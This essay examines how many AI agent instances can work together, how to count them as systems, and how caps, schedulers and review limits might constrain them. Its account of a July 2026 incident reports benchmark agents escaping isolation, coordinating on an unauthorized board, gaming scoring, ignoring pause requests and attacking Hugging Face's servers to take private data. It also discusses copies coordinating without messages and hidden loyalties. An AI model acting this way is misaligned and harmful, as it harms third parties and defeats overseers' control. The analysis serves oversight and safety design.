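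The equal-compute tests mostly used fairly short tasks, on which a single agent can keep track of everything it needs. On longer tasks, one instance's limited context may become an obstacle that more time doesn't remove. In a September 2026 paper described by Understanding AI, researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams scored higher on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. This is direct evidence that a group can do something one agent can't, though it comes from a handful of examples.

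Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared three ways to organize 100 agents: all working alone, ten teams of ten, or one team of 100. Team members shared a forum but had no manager. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. The study used 12 long tasks, including speeding up chip software, writing a formal mathematical proof and developing a browser exploit. Each agent had 12 hours, and a scoring program kept the best result.

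Ten teams of ten did better than 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. On the mathematical proof, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best team scored 54.8. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and it scored 8% to 30% lower than the ten smaller teams on all four. On two of those tasks, it even scored below the best of the 100 agents working alone.

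They explain this with a simple model. Suppose that the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Separate agents get the full benefit of many attempts but have a low mean. A single large team counts as one attempt, so it gets no benefit from picking the best and has to rely on a higher mean. Small teams have a higher mean than separate agents and still allow several attempts. The model correctly predicted whether the small teams would beat separate agents on 9 of the 12 tasks. It did badly where the scores were far from a normal distribution.

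On one task, classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. A team of ten averaged 79.0. The single agent had nearly stopped improving, so it might never have matched the team by continuing the same session. This is a problem for the formula N^λ, which holds only if one instance can eventually achieve what the team does.

Starting again would help a single agent, though. Given the average and spread that Wang and colleagues report for single agents, the best of about 55 separate 12-hour attempts should match an average team of ten. One agent could make those attempts in about four weeks. That would make the ten agents 55 times as fast as one, which would require a λ well above 1. So the team's advantage may still be one of speed, but much larger than Ord's range suggests. The first few instances that a cap allows can therefore matter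 much more than later ones.

Some gains from teamwork are smaller. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) compared a team with a single agent at finding routes on a map. Both typically took a little over seven minutes. The team ended with a better route in 18 of 20 runs, but its average score was only about 4% better.

Several findings suggest that a team can be too large. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a single team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64 on all four tasks. They cite earlier research in which large groups of people and of language models settled on one solution and stopped exploring others. In the Flag Game, described in the Croatian magazine Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* ("Can there be too many AI agents?"), each agent sees part of a national flag, and the group has to agree on the country. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard University found that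 groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups couldn't gather enough evidence, while larger ones split into opposing camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses.

The figure of 16 is specific to this game and shouldn't be read as a general limit. Agents that have to reach a consensus are especially prone to this kind of failure, and many harmful tasks don't require one. Wang and colleagues got more out of 100 agents by splitting them into ten teams that didn't communicate with each other than by putting them in one big team. A limit on team size would not have prevented that arrangement.

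Using more agents can sometimes make up for a weaker model. Eight Qwen teams, or 80 agents, cost about as much as five GPT-5.6 Sol agents and scored slightly higher on the mathematical proof, 52.0 to 47.9. At equal cost, the Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks. A cap on instances of a frontier model would therefore still let a larger group of weaker agents do some of the same work.

### The Navier-Stokes run

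The largest swarm of agents that a company has publicly described tried to determine whether smooth solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in three dimensions. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved it. The futurist Ramez Naam says about 10,000 agents worked at once during an 88-hour run. Independent mathematicians have not yet verified the proof, so it is still uncertain how much the run achieved.

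Even if the proof is right, it may not have needed 10,000 agents. Brown told Patel in an interview that he had no evidence that the problem required that many, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't checked, because running thousands of agents is so expensive. He gave most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." Brown has been the public face of OpenAI's multi-agent work, so he has little obvious reason to play it down.

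Even if his remark is true, the other 9,999 agents may have brought the result much sooner. The run used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for a single instance. If λ was between 0.5 and 0.7, much of that time went on coordination and repetition, and one instance could have done the job in one to six years. A group of 100 would have needed between 37 and 92 days. These figures use Ord's estimate for a different model, and they assume that one instance could stay on course for years, which nobody has shown.

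A weaker model might have failed with any number of agents, and a single agent running the stronger model might have taken years. If the proof needed both a strong model and many agents to be finished within a few days, there is no unique way to divide the credit between the two. On Brown's account, a cap of 100 agents would probably have delayed the proof but not prevented it. Preventing such a result would require limiting what the model itself can do.

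### Whether speed turns into capability

Naam thinks people expect far too much from large swarms of agents. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but he argues that they do much less to help AI solve harder problems. He ranks several kinds of diminishing returns. With a power law of exponent 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, and with an exponent of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are worse, because each tenfold increase in input adds the same fixed amount of output. When returns are worse than logarithmic, each tenfold increase adds less than the last, and the gains may stop altogether.

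He reads the clearest evidence on larger teams as logarithmic or worse. If so, even a billion copies of today's models would be unlikely to keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Wang and colleagues' results partly support him. In their model, each tenfold increase in separate attempts adds less to the best score than the one before, which puts this way of using agents on the lowest step of his ladder. But their small teams did much better than separate agents, so how agents work together can change the returns. Benchmark scores also have a maximum, so some flattening is inevitable as agents approach it.

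Naam mainly disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate. Forecasts of such acceleration usually assume large returns to extra researchers. He cites an illustrative model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. He also cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling effective research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. With Ord's range, doubling the number of instances makes the group only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The gap is large, although the comparison is loose because effective labor can include better researchers as well as more of them.

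Naam also points to figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments grew only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1. But this is a poor measure of what a swarm can do. Experiments also need chips and time, so their number might have stayed low even if the agents' work was excellent, and researchers use tokens for many other things. Naam says he has less data than he would like and his conclusion may have to change.

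The usual reply is that faster work can lead to more capable models, above all in AI research. As Understanding AI puts the argument, a swarm that runs experiments on how to improve AI makes the next model smarter, even though the swarm itself doesn't improve, and every instance of that next model starts from a higher level. If 100 agents can find in one month what ten would have found in three, the developer has a better model two months earlier and can use it for the next round of research.

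How much many instances can speed up AI research depends on how much of the work can happen in parallel. A training run takes weeks however many agents are waiting for it, which limits the total speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. Brown doesn't expect a hundredfold speedup of AI research any time soon, but he didn't rule out a threefold one, which would fit a year of progress into four months. The Microsoft and Berkeley researchers found that teams helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress along the way. Much of AI research consists of such tasks, so its λ may be above Ord's range.

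Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts should consider more than λ, because there may also be a limit, which technology can gradually raise, on how much human or machine research effort can be used at once. Standard economic models instead assume that enough research effort can always produce faster progress, even if each addition helps less than the last. If there is such a limit, a sudden supply of millions of AI researchers might not speed up progress until there were better ways to employ them.

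In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, predicts much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has begun to automate mathematics. He thinks this could lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. Naam's argument is about copies of today's models, so it doesn't directly contradict this, but the two disagree about whether many current agents can produce the better ones. The published experiments can't settle that, because they measure work on fixed tasks rather than the pace of research over several generations of models.

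Speed also affects what AI instances can achieve when somebody is trying to stop them. On Ord's range for λ, an intrusion that takes 10,000 instances two hours would take 100 instances between 20 and 50 hours, which might give defenders enough time to notice and respond. If the job is to repeat the same task against many unconnected targets, λ is close to 1, and the cap would slow the job about a hundredfold. But it would barely slow the attack on any single target if a few instances were enough for that attack.

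## When separate instances count as one system

What a large number of instances can achieve depends on which of them work together, and a count doesn't show this. The 30,000 agents that Anthropic had running at once in September 2026 might be one system, 30,000 separate systems, or something in between. A cap of 10,000 instances per system would remove two thirds of them if they counted as one system, but none if each counted separately. Anyone who sets such a cap therefore needs a rule for deciding which instances belong to the same system.

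### What instances can share

Concentration is the share of AI labor that belongs to one system, and "one system" can mean at least four things. Instances may run on the same weights, which gives them the same skills and the same faults. They may work for the same principal, who gains whatever power their work brings. They may pursue the same aim, as Karnofsky's argument requires. Or they may share a channel or a memory, such as a message board or a folder of notes, which lets them divide work and build on each other's results.

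Agents often share a principal without sharing a model, or the reverse. A company's customer-service agents and its coding agents serve one principal but may run on models from different developers. Two people bargaining over a used car might use agents that run on the same model, so the agents have identical weights but opposed aims.

Channels also connect agents indirectly. If one agent shares a folder with a second, and the second posts on a message board that a third reads, the first agent's findings can reach the third. The connected group can therefore be much larger than the group using any single channel.

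Shares of work are a better measure than shares of instances. Suppose 900 instances of a small model do half of the useful work and 100 instances of a large model do the other half. Half of the work then runs on the large model's weights, although that model accounts for only a tenth of the instances.

### Five cases

| Case | Weights | Principals | Aims | Channel or memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
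| A thousand isolated instances serving different users | One set | A thousand | A thousand tasks | None |
| The same thousand with a message board | One set | A thousand | May converge | Shared |
| One instance running a thousand times faster | One set | One | One | A single context |
| Different developers' models with a common aim | Several sets | Several | One | Perhaps none |
| Successive instances that share a notes file | Usually one set | Usually one | Usually inherited | Shared over time |

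A thousand isolated instances answering different people's questions count as separate systems for most purposes, because none of them can use another's results. They could all still go wrong in the same way, because they have the same weights.

Once a thousand separate instances share a message board, they can pool what they learn and agree on a plan that their users know nothing about. Counting instances misses this change, which matters most, because there are still a thousand of them, with the same weights, users and assigned tasks.

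The fast instance is the most concentrated of the five, yet a cap on instances treats it as the smallest possible system. On Ord's range for λ, a thousand instances working on one job are 32 to 126 times as fast as one. A single instance running a thousand times faster could do the job almost a thousand times as fast, because it has no other instances to coordinate with, except where it had to wait for an experiment or a person. Present hardware is far from this, since the chip in the earlier example writes at most 40 tokens a second for one instance and a thousandfold speedup would require 40,000. But smaller speedups are plausible, and they make the number of instances a worse guide to the amount of labor.

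Models from different developers could pursue a common aim while each company saw only a modest number of its own instances. Karnofsky had this possibility in mind when he doubted that having many AI companies would protect people. But without a way to communicate, the models wouldn't be an effective team. They would duplicate each other's work, as did the 100 separate agents that Wang and colleagues compared with small teams.

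A cap of one instance at a time would allow successive instances, because they never run simultaneously. If a thousand instances each work for an hour and leave notes for the next, together they do nearly six weeks of continuous work. A one-hour limit on each instance would do little to limit the project's length, because each instance can continue from the previous one's notes. How much progress carries over depends on how good the notes are and whether the next instance follows them.

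Which instances to count as one system depends on the harm a limit is meant to prevent. If the concern is coordination, the system is the group of instances connected by communication channels, while for simultaneous failures it is all the instances that share the same weights. A common aim matters most for a takeover, but nobody can determine an aim from server logs. Limits therefore have to rely mainly on weights, principals and communication channels, which people can at least try to observe.

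### Thin and thick identity

Lawyers face a similar problem when an AI agent breaks the law. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI assistant improve their home internet connection. A future version of Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which work with another company's models, some small open models and a network-mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defense contractor's network. The open models no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude agent that approved the connection. The Claudes could count as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as 18, because each has its own task and memory.

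Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. Thin identity ties each action to a human principal, much as banks have to know who is behind an account. Thick identity separates the agents into stable units with coherent goals, so that a penalty can fall on the agent that did wrong. They consider thin identity insufficient because principals often can't foresee or monitor what their agents do. Similarly, if the law could punish only the employer for a murder committed by an employee, it would give the employee, who is best able to prevent the murder, no incentive to do so.

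Thick identity is much harder to establish. A human's goals stay with one body, while a single conversation with a model can move between chips in different places. A cluster of copies may share a goal, compete, or do some of both. Arbel and colleagues suggest letting AIs hold property through corporations, because this would give agents a reason to share control only with others that have the same goals.

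A regulator can cap a group with less information than a court needs, since a court has to identify the agent that did wrong. The regulator can count every instance that might belong to the group. All 18 Claudes would count toward the household's limit, whether they are one agent or several. This is strict on harmless uses, but the regulator doesn't have to settle what an agent is.

Thin identity would therefore be enough for a cap on each principal, as long as principals can't hide which agents are theirs. Arbel and colleagues expect people to obscure their links to agents that might make them liable. Starting another instance is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or creating a shell company. A user could spread 10,000 instances over a hundred accounts, with only 100 on each. Agents that serve different people could also cooperate while every principal stays within the cap.

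### How copies can fail together

An instance's output depends on its weights, its context and some randomness in the choice of tokens. Instances with the same weights tend to respond alike to similar contexts, even if they don't communicate. Text on a web page that misleads one instance will probably mislead many of the others that read it.

Suppose each of 1,000 instances has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 instances fail each day, and a day with 30 failures is extremely unlikely. If instead all the failures come from one flaw that some event triggers on one day in a hundred, all 1,000 instances fail on that day and none fail on the other 99. The average is still 10 failures a day, but the worst day has 100 times that many.

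Real cases lie between these extremes. If N instances each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ (rho), the variance of the number of failures is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

In the example, the number of failures has a standard deviation of about 3 if instances fail independently, and about 32 if the correlation between them is only 0.1. A developer who measures how often single instances fail learns the failure rate p but not the correlation ρ, and could badly underestimate how many instances will fail on the worst day.

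A cap on instances limits how many can fail at once but doesn't change the correlation between their failures (ρ). Dividing the work among different models could lower ρ, although models trained on similar text may also share faults. Human workforces have correlated failures too, for instance when everyone relies on the same faulty manual, but people differ more in training and temperament than exact copies do.

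Copies might even coordinate without communicating. An instance trying to cooperate with the others can consider what it would do in their place, and because they have the same weights, its answer is good evidence of what they will do. Friends who lose each other in a strange city reason this way when they both head for the main station. Cutting every communication channel makes such coordination much harder but can't rule it out.

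### Why copies need not share an aim

An instance's aim comes partly from its context, which is why the two agents bargaining over a car can want opposite things. The kind of aim that training produces also matters. If a model's weights make every instance want the model to stay in use, a thousand instances want the same outcome, and none of them has a reason to care which one brings it about. If the weights instead make each instance want a high score on its own task, the instances are more like a thousand students who each want a good grade. They may study together, but they won't necessarily make sacrifices for one another, and they may compete for scarce textbooks.

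A group of the second kind is easier to break up, because its members cooperate only while it suits them. It can still do a lot of harm if many of them face the same obstacle and believe the same forbidden act would remove it. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. It intended each agent to work alone, but some found ways to communicate and reach the internet, and then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about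 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, nearly a week after the attack had ended, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

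The board began when an agent that was stuck on its exercise left a message asking others for help. It posted the message through an internal service from which all the agents could obtain software. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. According to OpenAI, 198 of the benchmark's 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the board were among those 198.

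The agents had different exercises, but those that were stuck all looked for a way to pass without solving them. Within hours they had worked out how to obtain the expected answers. A paper about the benchmark had led them to believe that the scoring system would check how they got the answers, but OpenAI's version didn't. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find information about it. The message board made this worse by spreading the false belief along with the useful discoveries.

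The evidence on motives mostly fits the comparison with students. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labeled 97 as interested in the scoring system and 21 as interested in helping other agents or the group, though the investigators didn't check these labels carefully. Some agents went further than self-interest would suggest. Coordinators asked agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks, and some agreed. At least one volunteer had little to lose, because it had already concluded that its own chances were close to zero.

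During the incident, one instance also succeeded another. About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined that had the same exercise as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent its notes to the newcomer, which called the founder a predecessor and continued its research. The newcomer went on to direct much of the group's work, and it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it.

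Several details show how alike copies can be. Two agents thought of creating a personal mailbox on the board about five hours apart, apparently independently. Agents often understood messages that seemed to the investigators to contain too little information, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. A large group of people from different backgrounds would probably have included someone who raised the alarm.

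But the group was far from a single mind. Agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and sometimes impersonated one another by mistake. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out, and OpenAI quotes others that called it unethical and declined to join. Others objected to a particular tactic, such as emailing a dataset's owner through a system the agents had broken into, but continued with the rest of the attack. These objections rarely made much difference. Of 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack, over 90% joined. One hesitated because nobody had authorized an attack on Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO".

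Agents with different weights also cooperated. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. A cap on either model alone would have missed part of the group.

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of how the agents thought. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They warn that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

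### Isolation as an assumption

OpenAI's agents counted as separate only because the company expected the barriers between them to hold. When the barriers failed, many of the agents became one connected group within days, without any new instances. A developer who relies on isolation to keep instances separate should therefore ask how many could connect if one barrier failed. Instances that use the same internal service are an obvious group to count together.

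That gives an upper limit, and the real group may be much smaller. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents used the board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. The result might also differ for a thousand instances serving different customers, since all of these agents worked for OpenAI and many had exercises they couldn't solve. OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software can reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during these exercises more than a hundredfold.

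An earlier episode suggests that shared weights can work as a kind of memory. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other on the same software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after heavy agent traffic crashed it, which also erased the notes. The agents started a new board within days. According to OpenAI, the internal model had been in training while the old board existed, and training had sometimes rewarded it for using improvised channels. Deleting the messages didn't remove that habit, and instances that never shared a channel could still have learned to look for one.

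### The remedies OpenAI announced

In August 2026, OpenAI announced changes to its security, monitoring, training and incident response:

- stronger isolation for agents that run risky code, with separate layers of network limits and less access to shared services;
- tighter control over access to model weights, and continuous automated tests of its defenses;
- automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation;
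- alerts that page staff, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false;
- tools that can stop evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task;
- training that teaches models to stop when a task is broken, keep within their permissions and distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents;
- clearer rules about which events staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and about who can stop a run.

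OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. None of these measures limits how many agents may run at once, work on one evaluation or share a service. The tools for stopping evaluations and the rule about unauthorized coordination come closest, but both apply after something has gone wrong, however many agents are involved.

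It is reasonable to put monitoring ahead of a limit on simultaneous agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A limit would have been less reliable because OpenAI launched the agents in several waves, and the messages stayed on the board from one wave to the next. If it had run only 100 agents at a time, each group could have continued from the previous group's notes. The work would have taken longer, which might have given staff more time to notice, but a smaller group would also have produced less of the traffic that drew attention in early July.

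A cap would still have been useful if monitoring had failed, and OpenAI's first responses did fail. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and in late June responders linked unusual activity to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop it. Better monitoring helps only if people act on what it detects, while a cap applies even when they misjudge an alert.

### Few minds and few owners

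Labor can also be concentrated without any agents breaking their rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led work on the AI 2027 scenario, worries that about ten "minds" could end up deciding almost everything. The number makes sense if each set of weights counts as one mind. If a few companies train all the leading models and people hand them most decisions, billions of instances might reflect only a handful of distinct judgments.

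How serious this is depends on how much of each decision the model's weights determine. Someone who tells an agent to order a certain part from a certain supplier has already made the decision, while someone who asks it to choose the best job applicant leaves much of the judgment to the model. If a million employers leave that choice to the same model, applicants rejected by one may be rejected by all the others, even though the employers aren't coordinating.

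The models' owners are a further concern. Seizing power has always required the help of many people, and some of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. It describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties built into them, and a small group with sole access to the most powerful systems.

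A secret loyalty would make the thousand isolated instances count as one system. If their weights made them favor one person whenever that person's power was at stake, they would all have the same principal when it mattered most, even if each had served its own user faithfully for years. Checking who owned each account wouldn't reveal the loyalty.

Copies of a model are also likely to obey or refuse together. If a model reliably refuses to help with a coup, every copy will refuse, whereas one can't expect every soldier in an army to do so. If someone trains the model to obey, all the copies may help. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to make models refuse such requests and to check them for hidden loyalties. They also want several independent groups to have access to the strongest capabilities.

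A cap on each organization could limit how much labor its leader commands, if the leader can't lift it. But an uneven cap could make concentration worse. Suppose ten organizations run 1,000 equally capable instances each, and a rule cuts nine of them to 100 but exempts the tenth. The total falls from 10,000 instances to 1,900, while the exempt organization's share rises from 10% to 53%.

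## Capping the number of instances

Once a developer has decided which instances belong to one system, limiting their number is mostly an engineering problem. The usual tool is a scheduler, a program outside the model that starts instances and records which ones are running.

### How a scheduler enforces a limit

Suppose the agent that is replacing the online shop's payment system wants another sub-agent. It can't start one itself, because only the scheduler holds the credentials for running the model. The process then has five steps:

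1. The agent sends the scheduler a request that describes the job.
2. The scheduler works out which model, user and task the new instance would belong to. It uses the credentials of the agent making the request, since the text of the request could be wrong or dishonest.
3. It compares the number of live instances with every limit that applies.
4. If there is room under all of them, it reserves a place and starts the instance. If not, it refuses the request or puts it in a queue.
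5. When the instance finishes, the scheduler frees the place.

Several limits can apply to one request. Suppose a company allows 20 instances per task, 50 per user and 10,000 per model. The payment task has 11 instances, and the same developer is running three other tasks with 13 each, for a total of 50. The payment task could have nine more under its own limit, but the scheduler rejects the request because the developer has reached the per-user limit.

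The accuracy of the count depends on how it is implemented. The scheduler has to reserve a place when it checks the count, or two requests that arrive together could both take the last place. It also has to detect instances that crash, usually by checking for a regular signal from each. An instance whose signal stops may have only lost its connection and still be running, so the scheduler should shut it down before giving its place to another. If a company enforces a limit of 1,000 separately in each of five data centers, up to 5,000 instances can run in total.

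If requests for instances above the cap are queued, an agent can line up 10,000 jobs and eventually get them all done, so the cap only slows it down. If they are refused, the agent has to do the work itself, drop it or ask again later. Queuing can also cause a deadlock. For example, if the cap is ten and ten running agents are each waiting for a helper, no helper can start. The scheduler could avoid this by not counting agents that are waiting, but then thousands of paused instances could be ready to resume without counting toward the cap.

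### Agents that start agents

A limit on how many sub-agents each agent may start does little to cap the total if sub-agents can start their own. If each agent may start ten, the first level has 10 sub-agents, the second 100 and the third 1,000. The task then runs on 1,111 instances, including the original agent, even though no agent has exceeded its limit.

Lowering the limit per agent helps less than one might expect, because the number of sub-agents depends heavily on the number of levels. The table shows only the number of sub-agents at the last level.

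| Limit per agent | 3 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 125 | 3,125 | About 9.8 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

The remedy is to make each sub-agent share its parent's limit. One way is for the parent to divide its limit among its sub-agents. An agent with a limit of 20 counts as one instance itself and can allocate the other 19. It might start ten sub-agents and let three of them start three more each, which uses up all 20. A sub-agent can pass on only what it has received, so the total can't exceed 20 however many levels there are.

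The other method applies a single cap to the whole task, and requests from every level count toward it. This leaves fewer slots unused, because a busy branch can use what a quiet one doesn't need, but one branch can also take every slot.

Both methods depend on the scheduler being able to trace each request to its original task. If a sub-agent schedules a job for the next morning and the scheduler treats it as a new task, the job gets a fresh allowance of 20 instances. The original task also gains extra instances if the sub-agent asks another team's agent for help and that agent starts them under its own limit. A strict scheduler would label all resulting work with the original task, but it can do this only for work that passes through systems it controls.

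### Limits in current products

Coding tools already combine some of these limits, mainly to control cost and load. Claude Code could create a tree of 1,110 sub-agents during a session, but would normally run no more than 20 at once.

Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, can direct up to 100 sub-agents. Moonshot advertises this number as a strength, so it is closer to a performance claim than a safeguard. Anyone can also download the model's weights and run them with different software, which could allow more sub-agents.

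A default limit that suits cost control may be too weak for safety, even if the number is right. A user paying the bill can reasonably raise the limit for a large job. A safety cap has to stay in place even when the user is in a hurry, and the agent must not be able to change it, because a cap set in a file the agent can edit is little better than an instruction.

### Davenport's proposal to outlaw large swarms

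Tom Davenport makes the most direct proposal for a count limit in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026). He wants governments to outlaw large swarms of AI agents. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, had already been calling for slower AI development and wanted to make those calls more specific. He argues that agents behave well and accurately only when a person follows and checks their work. He thinks this is possible with "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, and that with more, neither one person nor a group could keep track of everything. He adds that the potential for mischief seems to grow with the number of agents.

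Ten is a rough figure, and the right number surely depends on the work. A person might struggle to follow two agents that trade shares every second but easily follow thirty that each send one report a day. A group of people might also be able to follow more agents by dividing them up, as managers divide up a large workforce. If one person can follow ten agents, a hundred people should be able to follow a thousand.

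Dividing the agents among supervisors works less well if the agents talk to one another. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. If each of the hundred supervisors watches ten agents, only 4,500 of those pairs, less than 1%, share a supervisor. A plan that develops through messages between the other pairs might look harmless to everyone who sees part of it. Davenport's argument is therefore much stronger against swarms than against large numbers of separate agents.

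A law against swarms would also have to cover swarms that nobody intended. OpenAI meant the agents that attacked Hugging Face to work alone, so a ban on deliberately building large swarms would not have covered them. It would have to make developers responsible for keeping agents apart, or limit how many could connect if the barriers between them failed.

The ban would hold back some useful work. Davenport mentions the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on a mathematics problem as a sign that swarms are growing. By Ord's estimates of λ, ten agents would have needed roughly four to fifteen months to do what those agents did in 88 hours, if ten could do it at all. If Naam is right that large swarms mostly save time, the ban would delay many results but prevent few. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the result, since waiting a year for a medical treatment could do a great deal of harm, while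 waiting a year for a proof does little.

### How much work people can check

Davenport's reasoning also suggests a way to set a limit by measurement. Suppose a developer has four hours a day for reviewing code and needs 20 minutes to check a change properly. That is enough for 12 changes a day. If each agent produces three, the developer can supervise four agents. In general, the largest number of agents is

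(reviewers × review time per day) ÷ (changes per agent per day × time per change)

With ten agents, 30 changes would arrive each day and 18 would go unread, leaving a backlog of 360 after 20 working days. The developer could keep up by spending eight minutes on each change, but the checks would be much less thorough. Adding agents beyond the fourth doesn't increase the amount of properly checked work.

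Open-source software gives some idea of how close people are to this point. Contributors usually propose changes through pull requests, which a project's maintainers review before adding the code. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in 2,807 repositories. In 40.2% of the repositories, at least two of these pull requests were open at the same time. Agents' unfinished work therefore often overlaps, and a count of live instances would miss this. The overlap doesn't show that two agents were running at once, because a pull request can stay open long after the agent has finished.

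Teams have not spread review across more people to keep up with agents' output. A researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) found that even in small repositories with more than 30 agent pull requests, most of those requests had a single reviewer. Twenty-five projects received agent pull requests at about the rate a professional developer produces code. One reviewer might manage that, since it is like having one more colleague, but would have little capacity for a tenfold increase.

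Some large projects already receive more contributions than people can review. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* describes a flood of pull requests to Transformers, the company's library for running AI models, while the team reviewing them stayed small. Maintainers labeled dozens of them "Code agent slop" and closed many within minutes of one another. Most contributions were incomplete or wrong, but they tended to cluster around real problems in the code, so rejecting them all would have thrown away useful information.

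GitHub, which hosts Transformers and millions of other projects, responded with a count limit. Schmalbach explains in *GitHub Is Capping the AI Pull Request Flood* that maintainers can now cap how many pull requests a person without write access (permission to change the code directly) may have open in a repository. Pull requests opened by a coding agent count toward the cap, but drafts don't. Each project chooses whether to set a cap and how high, and can exempt contributors it trusts.

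A limit on how many requests a contributor can have open caps the amount of unreviewed work, whether one agent or a hundred produced it. The maintainers don't need to know how many instances a contributor is running, which they couldn't find out anyway. The limit also adjusts to the pace of review, because a contributor can open another request as soon as the maintainers have dealt with an earlier one.

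Hugging Face's PyBot experiment in November 2026 applied a similar rule, limiting each agent to two open requests. Under such a rule, the total can still grow with the number of agents, and 500 agents could have 1,000 requests open. To protect reviewers, a project would also need to limit the total.

The main weakness of limiting pull requests as a safety measure is that reviewers see only what an agent submits. An agent could copy private data or break into a server while working and then submit a good change. A limit based on human review would have to count the actions that could do harm, including purchases, messages and connections to other systems. People can check far fewer agents at that level of detail, which brings the number back toward Davenport's ten.

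### Letting agents watch agents

The obvious alternative is to let other agents do the checking. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands and that keeping a human in the loop, though common, isn't always recommended. A monitor can read every action of every agent without the limits of human stamina, and the developer can add monitors as the number of agents grows.

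Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers and writes about AI, had expected people to decide how groups of agents should divide their work, much as they design a company. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he says he now thinks that organizing work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". His own agents also catch his mistakes. One noticed that he had put the wrong project number in an email about a permit, and drafted a correction.

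This is good evidence that a group of agents can work well without people directing each one, but much weaker evidence that people needn't supervise the group, because a well-organized swarm with a harmful aim is more dangerous than a badly organized one. Catching a wrong project number is also easier than catching an agent that is trying to hide something.

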